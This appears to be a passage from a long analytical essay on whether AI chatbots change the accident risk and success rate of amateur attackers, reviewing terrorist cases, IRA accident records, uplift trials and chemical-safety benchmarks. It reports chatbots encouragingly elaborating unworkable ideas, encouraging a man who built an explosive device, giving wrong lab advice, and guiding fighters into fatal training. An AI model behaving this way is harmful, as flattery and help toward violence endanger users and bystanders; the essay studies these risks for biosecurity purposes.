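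A book about the attacks describes Anders Breivik as having "no previous knowledge" of explosives, as quoted in Feldman's review, *The Dynamics of a Terrorist Targeting Process* (2015). He took the bomb from idea to use without scientific training or an apprenticeship, relying heavily on online sources, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia post about the RAND paper. Brent and McKelvey argue that his work was easily more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory, and that if written guidance was enough for him, it could be enough for someone making a biological weapon.

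Brent and McKelvey also try to break practical know-how into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, that text can convey and AI can therefore teach. They no longer count knowledge as tacit once somebody has put it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this reduces tacit knowledge to a set of laboratory tips and ignores the kinds that people can't write down. They therefore disagree partly about what "tacit" means. The practical question is how much a novice would still have to learn by hand after reading everything that anyone could write, and nobody has measured that for a chemical attack.

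The Norwegian case offers some support to both sides. His notes, as *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarises them, show that following instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. In Kenney's terms, he started with techne and built up some métis by himself. That counts against the claim that a learner needs a teacher present, but it also suggests that a less persistent reader would have failed with the same instructions.

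He also built only one of the three bombs that he told the court he had planned. Making one was "much more difficult than I had thought", he said, according to Views and News from Norway's *Royal Palace was Breivik's third target* (2012). He ran short of material as well, so lack of skill was not his only problem. The bomb killed eight people. The shooting, which was easier to carry out, killed 69, according to The Independent. That was about 90% of the day's deaths, although Feldman's review says he also had little experience of shooting.

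He was also unusual in preparing the bomb on a farm he had rented. An accident there would probably have hurt nobody else, unlike many of the accidents in the drug laboratory records.

### What successes and failures can prove

One success shows that a lone amateur can learn from written sources, but not how often such people succeed. The public record of his case would look the same whether he was the only one to succeed out of ten people who made a serious attempt with the same sources, or out of 1,000.

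War on the Rocks reports that the Boston Marathon bombers used instructions from an al-Qaeda online magazine. They too are famous because their bombs went off. Nobody knows how many other readers tried the instructions, failed and told no one.

Known failures are also a selected sample, which can bias the picture in either direction. People who gave up are missing from the records, which makes written help look more effective than it is. But police publicise the plots they stop, and reporters enjoy stories about incompetent terrorists, which can make amateurs look less capable than they are. Kenney's doctors are well known partly because they failed in two major cities within two days.

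A dataset of cases chosen by a fixed rule is better than a list of famous ones. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, covers 110 bomb cases from 2009 to 2024 that led to federal charges. Police and intelligence agencies stopped 80% of them before the attack began. About 11% succeeded, and roughly 9% failed for technical or operational reasons.

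So about 22 cases got past the police, and a little over half of those succeeded. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Even a third is too high to dismiss homemade bombs as beyond amateurs. But plotters who avoid arrest may be more careful than the rest, so the rate might not apply to those the police stopped. The study also doesn't report which defendants learned only from written sources and which had a trainer.

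The 80% figure is better evidence about policing than about skill. In 38 of the cases, the court records described only precursors or materials, and the plot had not developed enough to show how the plotter would have used a bomb. Some of the other plotters never had a real bomb. In Portland, Oregon, in 2010, for example, a man tried to set off what he believed was a vehicle bomb at a Christmas tree lighting. A plotter with a fake bomb can try to detonate it without ever having done dangerous work.

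The dataset is almost no use for studying injuries to attackers. Benda and Doctor don't count injuries, and they include a case only if prosecutors charged somebody. A man killed at home by his own bomb would normally be left out because he could not be charged. A survivor would also be left out if prosecutors could not establish a terrorist motive. The low share of technical failures therefore doesn't show that accidents were rare.

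### Bomb-makers killed by their own bombs

The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969 until the 1990s, has a longer and deadlier record of accidents. The Independent's *Terrorists killed by their own devices* (1996) estimated that about 120 of its members had died in premature explosions or accidental shootings. Dozens of members of loyalist groups, which opposed the IRA, also died from their own devices.

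A later count provides a rough check. The Irish Examiner's *IRA killed 1,706 in Troubles*, using records from CAIN, an archive at the University of Ulster, reports that the IRA lost 276 members. Of those, 132 caused their own deaths or were killed by their own side. The 132 include hunger strikers and alleged informers, so fewer than 132 died in accidents. On the other hand, the compiler of the index CAIN publishes says he left out accidental shootings, which the newspaper's estimate includes. The two figures can't be matched exactly, but even if only 60 members died in accidents, that would be more than a fifth of the 276.

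According to The Independent, the accidents happened regularly in the 1970s but had become rare by the 1990s. The newspaper reports that the IRA learned in the late 1970s to make its devices safer for the people handling them.

Researchers have also found that militant groups learn, though this doesn't prove that learning caused the decline in deaths. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) describes a study of learning in five groups and movements, including the IRA and Aum Shinrikyo. Jackson, in *Organizational Learning and Terrorist Groups*, explains that groups have to learn new abilities from experience and that they store the lessons in routines that guide later operations. That fits the IRA's record, but the number of explosions in Northern Ireland also fell sharply after the early 1970s. A proper test would compare deaths per bomb,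 which the newspaper's estimate does not allow.

The IRA had more than 20 years of experience by November 1991, but that did not protect all its newcomers. That month, Patricia Black, 18, and Frank Ryan, 26, died in St Albans, north of London, while trying to bomb a military band. Ryan had been a member for less than a year.

A lone amateur is even worse off. When a bomb killed an IRA member, the survivors could work out what had happened and warn the others. A man who dies working alone has no colleagues to learn from his death, so the next person to try starts just as ignorant. The accident rate among unconnected amateurs could therefore stay high for decades while a group's rate falls.

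#### Where the accident happens

Some of the IRA's accidents killed more outsiders than members.

| Premature explosion | IRA members killed | Outsiders killed |
|---|---|---|
| House in Londonderry, 1970 | 3 | 2 |
| East Belfast, early 1970s | 4 | 4 |
| Customs office in Newry, 1972 | 3 | 6 |
| Shop on the Shankill Road, Belfast, 1993 | 1 | 9 |

The figures for Newry come from Magill's *The Killing Fields, 1971*, a chronology of the conflict, and the rest from The Independent. These are some of the worst cases, so they can't give an average. But the two explosions in residential areas killed seven members and six outsiders, while the two at the targets killed four members and 15 outsiders. In the model, an accident hurts the same number of outsiders, *b*, wherever it occurs. If *b* rises as an attacker gets closer to the target, partial uplift could make accidents more harmful without making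 them more frequent, because a novice who would have failed in his kitchen might fail in a crowded shop.

An attacker's death can also provoke another attack. James McDade, an IRA member, died in November 1974 while planting a bomb at a telephone exchange in Coventry. The Independent says the local IRA responded with the Birmingham pub bombings, which killed 21 people. This risk is small for a lone attacker, who has no organisation to avenge him.

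The IRA's skill did not prevent harm to civilians either. A method that protects the person handling a weapon does not protect passers-by. *The Role of Sectarianism in the Provisional IRA Campaign, 1969-1997*, based on a book that records every death in the conflict, counts 641 civilians killed by the IRA. Only 43 were the intended targets of planned killings that were not retaliation. The other 598 include retaliatory and unplanned killings as well as accidents and bystander deaths, so that figure does not show how many civilians the IRA killed by mistake.

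Chemical accidents would probably leave a different record from bomb accidents. An explosion is hard to hide and often kills the person holding the bomb, while someone with mild poisoning may recover without anyone finding out and try again. The IRA's experience shows that hazardous work can kill a large share of the people who do it, but it cannot be used to estimate an accident rate for chemicals.

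### How a chatbot differs from a manual

Before AI, some online help let people ask questions, which manuals could not do. *The Internet* (Stenersen, 2008) relays descriptions of forums where recruits could ask "trainers" questions. *Bomb Making for Beginners* (Stenersen, 2013) examines an online course hosted by one jihadist forum. Such help depended on finding someone willing and competent, whereas a chatbot is available to anyone at any hour, though it may refuse the request.

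Follow-up questions matter most when the reader has misunderstood something. A person who misreads a manual may carry the mistake through every later step. A chatbot may detect the mistake from the wording of his next question and correct it, and so could pass on some of the weakly tacit knowledge that a manual leaves out. In the model, such corrections could lower *a*, the chance of an accident, and raise *c*, the chance of completing an attack.

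But a chatbot can also introduce a mistake and then defend it. Printed instructions may be just as wrong and stated just as confidently, but every reader gets the same errors, so people who discover one can warn others. A chatbot may make an error in only one conversation, where nobody else will see it. It may also reassure someone whose doubts were justified or, unlike a manual, agree with a user's own bad idea. *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article on AI and bioterrorism, reports that when experts proposed unworkable ideas, Anthropic's models often elaborated on them encouragingly.

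Writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2026, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin use the term *false affordance* for something a tool appears to offer but doesn't. They expect AI's invented answers to cause terrorists problems, and so far they see AI making terrorists more efficient rather than giving them new abilities. But greater efficiency may still matter if it gets more people to the hazardous stage. False confidence could have the same effect. A friendly answer might persuade a nervous reader that he is ready, when a frightening manual might have put him off.

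Neither a manual nor a chatbot can give someone experience of physical work. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study, scientists said AI could not match the judgement they exercise through sight, touch and smell. One said AI could help plan small pieces of an experiment but not the whole of it. That limit may already be out of date, since newer models handle much longer tasks. The physical limit is harder to overcome, because a remote chatbot has only the information the user gives it, and a novice may not realise that a warning sign is worth mentioning.

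If an AI company finds that its chatbot gives dangerous answers, it can change the chatbot for all users at once, whereas nobody can recall a manual that has spread across the internet. Open-weight models are more like manuals in this respect, because their developers can't correct or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

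## Controlled tests of AI help for novices

An uplift trial can separate the effect of instructions from the determination of the person following them, which historical cases cannot do. Researchers give everyone the same task and access to the internet, and choose at random who may also use AI. Any difference between the two groups' results that is too large to be luck is the uplift. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such studies the gold standard for measuring how helpful AI is, but says they are slow and expensive.

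Researchers report uplift as a change in either the chance of success or the odds, which are the ratio of successes to failures. The two are easy to confuse. If 50 people in 100 succeed without AI and 80 in 100 succeed with it, the chance of success is 1.6 times as high, but the odds are four times as high, rising from 1:1 to 4:1.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran what was then the largest trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory. Earlier ones had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

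The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and 81% were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half were from biological fields, so many probably knew more theory than a typical member of the public. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

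Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them the techniques. For each task, they got a goal and a stock list that included unnecessary items, and had to work out the rest. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

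The five tasks resemble parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic code, though the participants used low-risk materials. Three of the tasks counted as the core.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
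| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished all three core tasks. With numbers this small, one or two participants could have reversed the order by chance. In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly on any single task, though the difference on the cell task came close to significance. That difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, with 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeding.

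Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted higher success rates, with 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group finishing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had based the size of the trial on even higher figures, so it was too small. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference to who finished.

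Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI lowers the success rate by about a quarter) to 2.62 (AI more than doubles it). Under the model, the probability that AI raised the success rate was about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was slightly lower, at 1.32.

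The clearest sign of a benefit came from the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of the DNA task. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. AI users also started more of the tasks, and they succeeded with the cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

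### Getting further without finishing

This pattern is partial uplift. AI probably helped people get further through the work, but there is no good evidence that more of them finished. In a biology laboratory with low-risk materials, someone who gets further and then fails loses some time and a few dishes of cells. If the later steps had been dangerous, AI would have exposed more people to them without a matching increase in the number who succeeded. In the model of who gets hurt, *h*, the share of people who reach hazardous work, would rise, while *c*, the chance that those who avoid an accident complete an attack, would change little.

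In a small example from the DNA task, AI users finished the reading stage and sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Some participants who made only partial progress might have succeeded with more time. The trial stopped everyone after eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues note that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. Righetti expected most successes among science graduates to come from those who persist for at least six months, and a two-month trial cannot show how much AI would help them.

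Participants in the trial also did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, any of which could stop a real attacker. The absolute success rates therefore overstate how often an amateur at home would succeed. The measured uplift could be too high or too low, because AI might help a lot with planning and very little with anything else.

### From biology to hazardous chemistry

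Like other trials with proxy tasks, this one could reveal almost nothing about injuries, especially as safety officers watched the participants continuously.

Participants could attempt the cell task as often as they liked, but in chemistry each attempt can be dangerous. The AI group needed fewer attempts at the cell task, and a similar reduction in chemistry would lower each person's risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt carries a 10% risk of an accident. Someone who needs five attempts has a 41% chance of at least one accident, while someone who needs three has a 27% chance. But if AI also persuades 50% more people to start, the total number who have accidents stays about the same, at 41 for every 100 people who would have started without AI.

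Biological and chemical work also differ in the number and length of their steps. Cells need care over days or weeks, and an early mistake may become visible only much later. Some chemical work is shorter and leaves fewer places to get stuck, so a low completion rate in the biology trial does not imply either a low or a high rate in chemistry. Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the practical skills to which researchers could extend its method. In the nearest existing study of novices and chemical weapons, Gupta and colleagues graded only written plans.

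### Wrong advice as a barrier

The trial's details weaken its apparent support for the view that tacit knowledge holds novices back. Researchers had expected the cell task to be hard because people traditionally learn the technique from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video can show a movement or what healthy cells look like, so anyone with a phone may be able to learn some of the skill that written instructions leave out.

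The AI users did worst relative to the internet group on the DNA task, where they had to select the right pieces and a suitable method on a computer before doing anything by hand. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, analysed the participants' conversations and notebooks.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, they found that only 33 had the right pieces, only 29 of those also had a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

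If 56 people had a workable plan, only 21% of them could carry it out, and poor manual skill looks like the main obstacle. If 29 people had one, 41% could carry it out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so part of the barrier was due to the AI rather than the novices.

The 41% may overstate how well the rest of the group would have done with the right plan, because the people who spotted that plan may also have been better in the laboratory. The recount covers only the AI group, so it cannot show that AI users chose wrongly more often than people who had only the internet. Some of the internet-only group may have made the same mistake after requesting too many pieces.

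The distinction still matters for how long the barrier will last, because a new model may give better advice but does not improve anyone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that older models handled badly written questions much less well. Novices often write such questions. On this evidence, the view that errors hold amateurs back was partly right about the models of mid-2025 but is a poor guide to those of December 2026.

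### Larger gains on a screen

Trials done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and ordinary internet search. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

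Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a more than threefold gain. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28% and those without it scored 5%. AI users beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

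Novices using AI often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the novices with AI scored 25% and a model by itself scored 49%. On a set of laboratory questions, the novices with AI scored 42% and the model 61%. People evidently failed to ask for what the models could provide, or received a good answer and changed it. The main exception was a very hard general exam, on which AI users scored 28% and the best model 21%. However, a few participants had found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

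AI made no clear difference on a long virology exercise for which every participant received the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper replaced much of the searching that AI would otherwise have done. An omitted instruction and some refusals by the models also affected this exercise, so that explanation is uncertain. If it is correct, the benefit of AI depends heavily on how hard the same information is to find elsewhere.

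Government tests point the same way as the Scale AI study. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with non-experts without it (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Like the Scale AI result, this figure is an odds ratio for a written task.

AISI also says that novices in its unpublished laboratory studies succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, however, heavier users did no better at the cell task. The link AISI found could reflect persistence, because determined people both ask more questions and try more often. AISI gives no success rate for a comparison group, so these results are weaker evidence of uplift than its 4.7 figure.

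The written-test results and the laboratory results are compatible, because a chatbot works with text and a written test measures the part of the job that can be done in text. Someone with a better plan may start sooner and with more confidence, then meet the same physical difficulties as everyone else.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

Uplift studies go out of date quickly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in a post about the Active Site trial that in-depth uplift studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

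*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, October 2026) reported a later randomised trial outside the life sciences, with 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. AI raised their productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks that went beyond their apprenticeship. The gains tended to be larger where apprentices did worst without AI, and those who knew more about AI generally gained more. The apprentices had years of related training and worked on computer problems, so the trial is closer to the Scale AI study than to laboratory work. It does show that AI can help people do tasks beyond their training, though in a field where mistakes seldom injure anyone.

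A large effect on skill need not produce an equally large effect on harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs, and the same would apply to chemistry. Their estimate covers disease outbreaks but not people injured along the way.

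### How often models are wrong about chemical hazards

Whether AI help makes hazardous work safer depends partly on how accurate the models' safety information is. Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025), in *ChEmREF*, tested six models on tasks done by emergency crews who respond to chemical spills and fires. The questions covered 1,035 hazardous chemicals. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, did best overall.

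| Task | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| Matching a chemical's common name with its other names and codes | 68.0% |
| Recommending what responders should do | 52.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions from safety quizzes | 63.9% |

The middle score is hard to interpret. Another AI model compared each recommendation with the official American guidebook and gave it no credit, half credit or full credit. A model whose answers were nearly all half right would score about the same as one whose answers were perfect half the time and useless otherwise. The first model might be safer for a fire crew if somebody on the crew knows enough to supply what is missing.

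When a recommendation called for a number, such as a distance, models often left it out or gave one that was much too high. GPT-4o's numbers were off by about twice the correct value on average. Overestimating a safe distance inconveniences more people but rarely causes poisoning, while a missing number leaves the reader to guess. The models did better on workplace rules than on technical questions about chemical hazards.

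A model specialised in chemistry did worse overall than GPT-4o, and its numerical errors were far larger. Knowing chemistry is evidently a different ability from knowing how to keep people safe around it. If models improve faster at helping with the work than at warning about its dangers, more amateurs could reach the hazardous stage without being any safer once there.

AISI has tested newer models, released up to October 2025, on the first of these abilities, troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions, and every leading model AISI now tests scores higher. The best scores on the biology questions were almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, or about 83%. Even these models therefore fell short on roughly one question in six, according to the AI models that graded the answers.

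These figures cannot show whether safety knowledge is lagging, because the gap between 53% and 83% could come from the older models, different questions or different scoring method that Surana and colleagues used. A fair comparison would require testing the same current model on both kinds of question. GPT-4o's scores are also a poor estimate of how often today's leading models make such mistakes.

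Two other tests, *LabSafety Bench* (2024) and *LABSHIELD* (2026), cover safety in scientific laboratories rather than emergencies. *LABSHIELD* adds hazards that a model has to see, on the grounds that laboratory dangers are common and often visually subtle. An amateur would have to send a chatbot a picture before it could spot these hazards, and 40% of the AI users in the Active Site trial never uploaded one.

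### Whether novices notice wrong answers

An error does less damage if the reader catches it. The Scale AI study is the most direct evidence on this, because its participants regularly recorded how confident they were. People with AI were more confident than people without it at every stage. They were also right more often when they said they were 100% sure, about 45% of the time compared with about 35% for the internet group.

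Both groups were badly overconfident. A smaller share of the AI group's certain answers were wrong, but AI can still increase the number of confident mistakes if it makes people certain more often. If each group gave 100 answers, the internet group might mark 20 as certain and the AI group 40 (these two counts are invented). At the accuracy rates in the study, 13 of the internet group's certain answers would be wrong, compared with 22 of the AI group's. The AI group would therefore have more people ready to act on a wrong answer.

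Whether AI raised confidence more than skill is less clear. The share of answers that sounded confident rose by about 33 percentage points, while accuracy rose by about 12. But an AI model judged how confident the answers sounded, and people often copied the chatbot's wording, so some answers may have sounded more confident than the people who gave them felt.

About 83% of the AI users tried to verify answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. Yet people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, probably because the models' answers were more accurate than their own. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a novice who corrects half of its errors but also overrules a quarter of its correct answers ends up with 70 right answers, 10 fewer than if he had copied the model.

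That lesson does not apply as well to dangerous work, where some mistakes do more harm than others. Overruling a correct answer about how to write up a result wastes an afternoon, but accepting a wrong answer about a hazard could injure someone. A novice who can't tell which answers concern his safety does not know which ones to question most.

People lose some of their trust in AI with experience. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI users had seen the advice fail, and they were not simply having a harder time, since both groups reported similar effort and frustration. A failure in that laboratory meant dead cells or an unusable sample, and the participant could try again the next morning, but with a toxic chemical, the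 first clear sign of bad advice might be an injury.

AI may also help people do something without teaching them how it works. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students at an American university. In comparisons within the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also participated much less in their online courses. Brosch and colleagues found that AI help did not reduce the apprentices' immediate understanding of their tasks. The results may differ because a course lasts months, whereas the apprentices answered questions soon after the work.

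People who reach the stage of hazardous work without AI have mostly taught themselves something on the way. If AI lets people get that far without learning as much, less skilled people will join them. Suppose 50 people reach hazardous work without AI, each with a 20% risk of an accident, so that 10 have one. AI then cuts their risk to 15% but brings in another 50 people whose risk is 35%. Accidents rise from 10 to 25 and the average risk from 20% to 25%, even though AI made the work safer for the original 50.

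## Recorded cases of people who relied on AI

Someone who uses AI to prepare real violence can die from a bad answer, while a participant in a laboratory trial risks a ruined sample. The most detailed evidence about such violent users comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of Boko Haram for *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, published in July 2026. The group used AI for conventional weapons and tactics, so its experience is only a comparison for chemical attacks.

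### What former Boko Haram members reported

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people from both of the movement's main factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees described using chatbots before, during and after operations. The tools helped them identify captured equipment, repair weapons, adjust tactics and review what had gone wrong. They also said AI had made their bombs more powerful. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that their bombs also caused fewer casualties in their own ranks.

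"Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner. If he is right, AI made the attackers less likely to have an accident (a lower *a* in the model) and increased the number of people an attack hurts (a higher *v*), as people who worry about accurate help would predict. But the remark is one man's impression, and nobody has counted the group's accidents before and after it began using AI.

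Another former fighter gave casualty figures for an attack, though not for accidents. He said the group once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. At the same death rate, a force of 20 would lose six. The group could therefore lose 54 fewer fighters, even though the risk to each one who took part would be the same.

These accounts have the usual weaknesses of memory. Juelich did the interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026), and ASIS International says that most of the AI use they cover dates from 2024. Former fighters may credit a chatbot with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign operatives who trained them. The sample also leaves out the dead, including any bomb-maker who died because he followed a wrong answer, though his former comrades might mention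 him.

The study does not measure how much AI added, and HSToday notes that it does not claim AI made possible any attack that could not have happened otherwise. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage from the report, which says that several improvements together allowed complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks, that no single improvement would have allowed. Even if that is correct, the group might have got some of the same improvements from a human adviser.

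#### The people asking were not the people at risk

Boko Haram's war has killed about 43,000 people, so its commanders were not amateurs. Both of the group's factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and passed their questions to a commander or team member, who sent back answers. In one training session, foreign operatives taught 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across one faction's territory.

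An organisation like this can learn from its accidents, as the IRA did. It can also test advice on people who didn't choose to ask for it. A commander who sends somebody else has less reason to be afraid than a lone amateur, who has to test the advice himself and might be stopped by fear, as Khaled Khayat was for a while in Sydney.

### Eighteen deaths in training

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) summarises an episode from the study in which people died trying to follow AI guidance. Defensive trenches had stopped fighters on motorcycles from reaching a Nigerian military base, so their commanders reportedly asked a chatbot about jumping the trenches. Eighteen fighters died practising the jump and eight mastered it. Fighters reportedly got across in a later assault.

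That is more than two deaths for each person who learned the skill, but the death rate depends on how many people tried. It was 69% if only those 26 people tried, and 18% if 100 tried and most gave up or failed without serious injury. The figures also come from a former commander who described the training from memory, and he may have rounded them or heard them from somebody else.

AI may not have been the reason the fighters tried the jump. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* says they were copying a technique from a film. Without a chatbot, their commanders might have ordered the same practice with worse advice and lost more people, or they might have dropped the idea and lost no one. The deaths would be a result of AI only in the second case.

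The episode resembles partial uplift. The fighters reportedly got a technique from a chatbot but still had to learn the physical skill by practising, and the deaths happened during practice. Boko Haram could carry on after 18 deaths, as the IRA did after its own accidents.

It is less clear what the group gained. An editor of the AI Incident Database inferred that the story refers to an assault on the town of Kukawa in November 2024. A Nigerian news report from the time says the state governor praised the army for decisively defeating the attackers, but it does not mention AI. If the editor's inference is right, the fighters crossed the trenches but lost the battle.

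All the known deaths in training were among the fighters, which fits the view that errors mostly hurt attackers. But an accident with a toxic chemical might also endanger the family in the next flat, unlike a fall from a motorcycle.

### Plots in Europe and North America

*"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in October 2026, looks at people more like the lone amateur. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova focused on preparation for attacks rather than propaganda. They identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, although their analysis covers twelve violent plots.

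There were eleven recorded plots in 22 months, across two continents. The true number is probably higher, since police do not always reveal what they find on a suspect's phone. But even a complete count would not show how much AI helped. For example, in the first case in the analysis, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in the "potential planning of an attack", which could mean anything from getting a detailed plan to asking about opening hours.

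The number of recorded plots involving AI will grow as more people use chatbots, even if AI makes no difference to any plotter. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp increase, but chatbot use was also growing quickly among everyone else. If there are 100 plots a year and plotters use chatbots as often as other people do, then a rise in chatbot use from 10% to 40% of people would increase the number of plots involving AI from 10 to 40 without changing the total.

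A mention of AI in an indictment is better evidence of a suspect's intent than of his abilities. Prosecutors can use a chatbot conversation about an attack to show what the suspect intended, and it is just as useful in court if the answers were wrong or the model refused to give any. The German court that convicted J.J. similarly treated his poison instructions as evidence of intent, although they were unusable.

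To show that AI contributed, an investigator would need to know what the suspect could already do, what he got from the model and whether he acted on it. To show uplift, the investigator would also need to show that he would not have found the same thing elsewhere. Public accounts rarely establish more than the first of these.

### Who was hurt in individual cases

The best-documented attacks involve explosives, so they too serve only as comparisons for chemical attacks. On January 1, 2025, a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. The driver, a US soldier, had shot himself just before the explosion, so the device did not kill him. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him already public information, along with warnings. If so, it may have helped him only a little, though finding the information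 in one place could still have saved him time.

In May of that year, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who had brought it, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. He also seems to have had human help. Federal prosecutors alleged that another man sent him a large amount of material, stayed at his home for about two weeks, and experimented with him in the garage. The other man died in custody that June, before a court could test the allegations.

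A partner who supplies materials and works alongside a novice could easily matter more than a chatbot, so the case supports the claim that an attacker used AI but is poor evidence that AI made the attack possible. Bartkus's death is also hard to classify as an attacker injury, meaning unintended harm, because he may have meant to die.

#### An evacuation in Essex

A British case ended without an explosion. Police raided a three-bedroom flat in Pitsea, Essex, on March 10 and found a homemade explosive device, which an army bomb disposal unit disarmed. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) reported in November that the authorities evacuated 80 properties. If two people lived in each, about 160 had to leave.

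The occupant, a 38-year-old supermarket manager and father of two, went on trial for possessing explosives with intent to endanger life or cause serious damage. The charge is an allegation, and he may not have planned to attack anyone, since he was described in court as a "doomsday prepper". According to Columbia Gorge News, the court heard that he had named his chatbot, consulted it about the state of the world and been encouraged to prepare for a disaster.

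Unlike instruction, encouragement does not make a person better at handling explosives, but it may keep him going when he would otherwise have lost interest. In the model, it would raise *h*, the share of people who reach hazardous work, and leave their skill unchanged. A test of technical knowledge would not detect this effect. The court's account doesn't establish that encouragement had this effect in Essex, because a man who was already worried enough to talk to a chatbot about catastrophe might have built the device anyway.

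#### Arrest does not end the danger

On November 10, 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing more than a dozen people. Four days later, explosives that police had seized in a connected investigation blew up at a police station on the edge of Srinagar, killing nine people and injuring about 30, most of them police officers and other officials. The regional police chief said the second explosion was an accident that happened while a team was taking samples.

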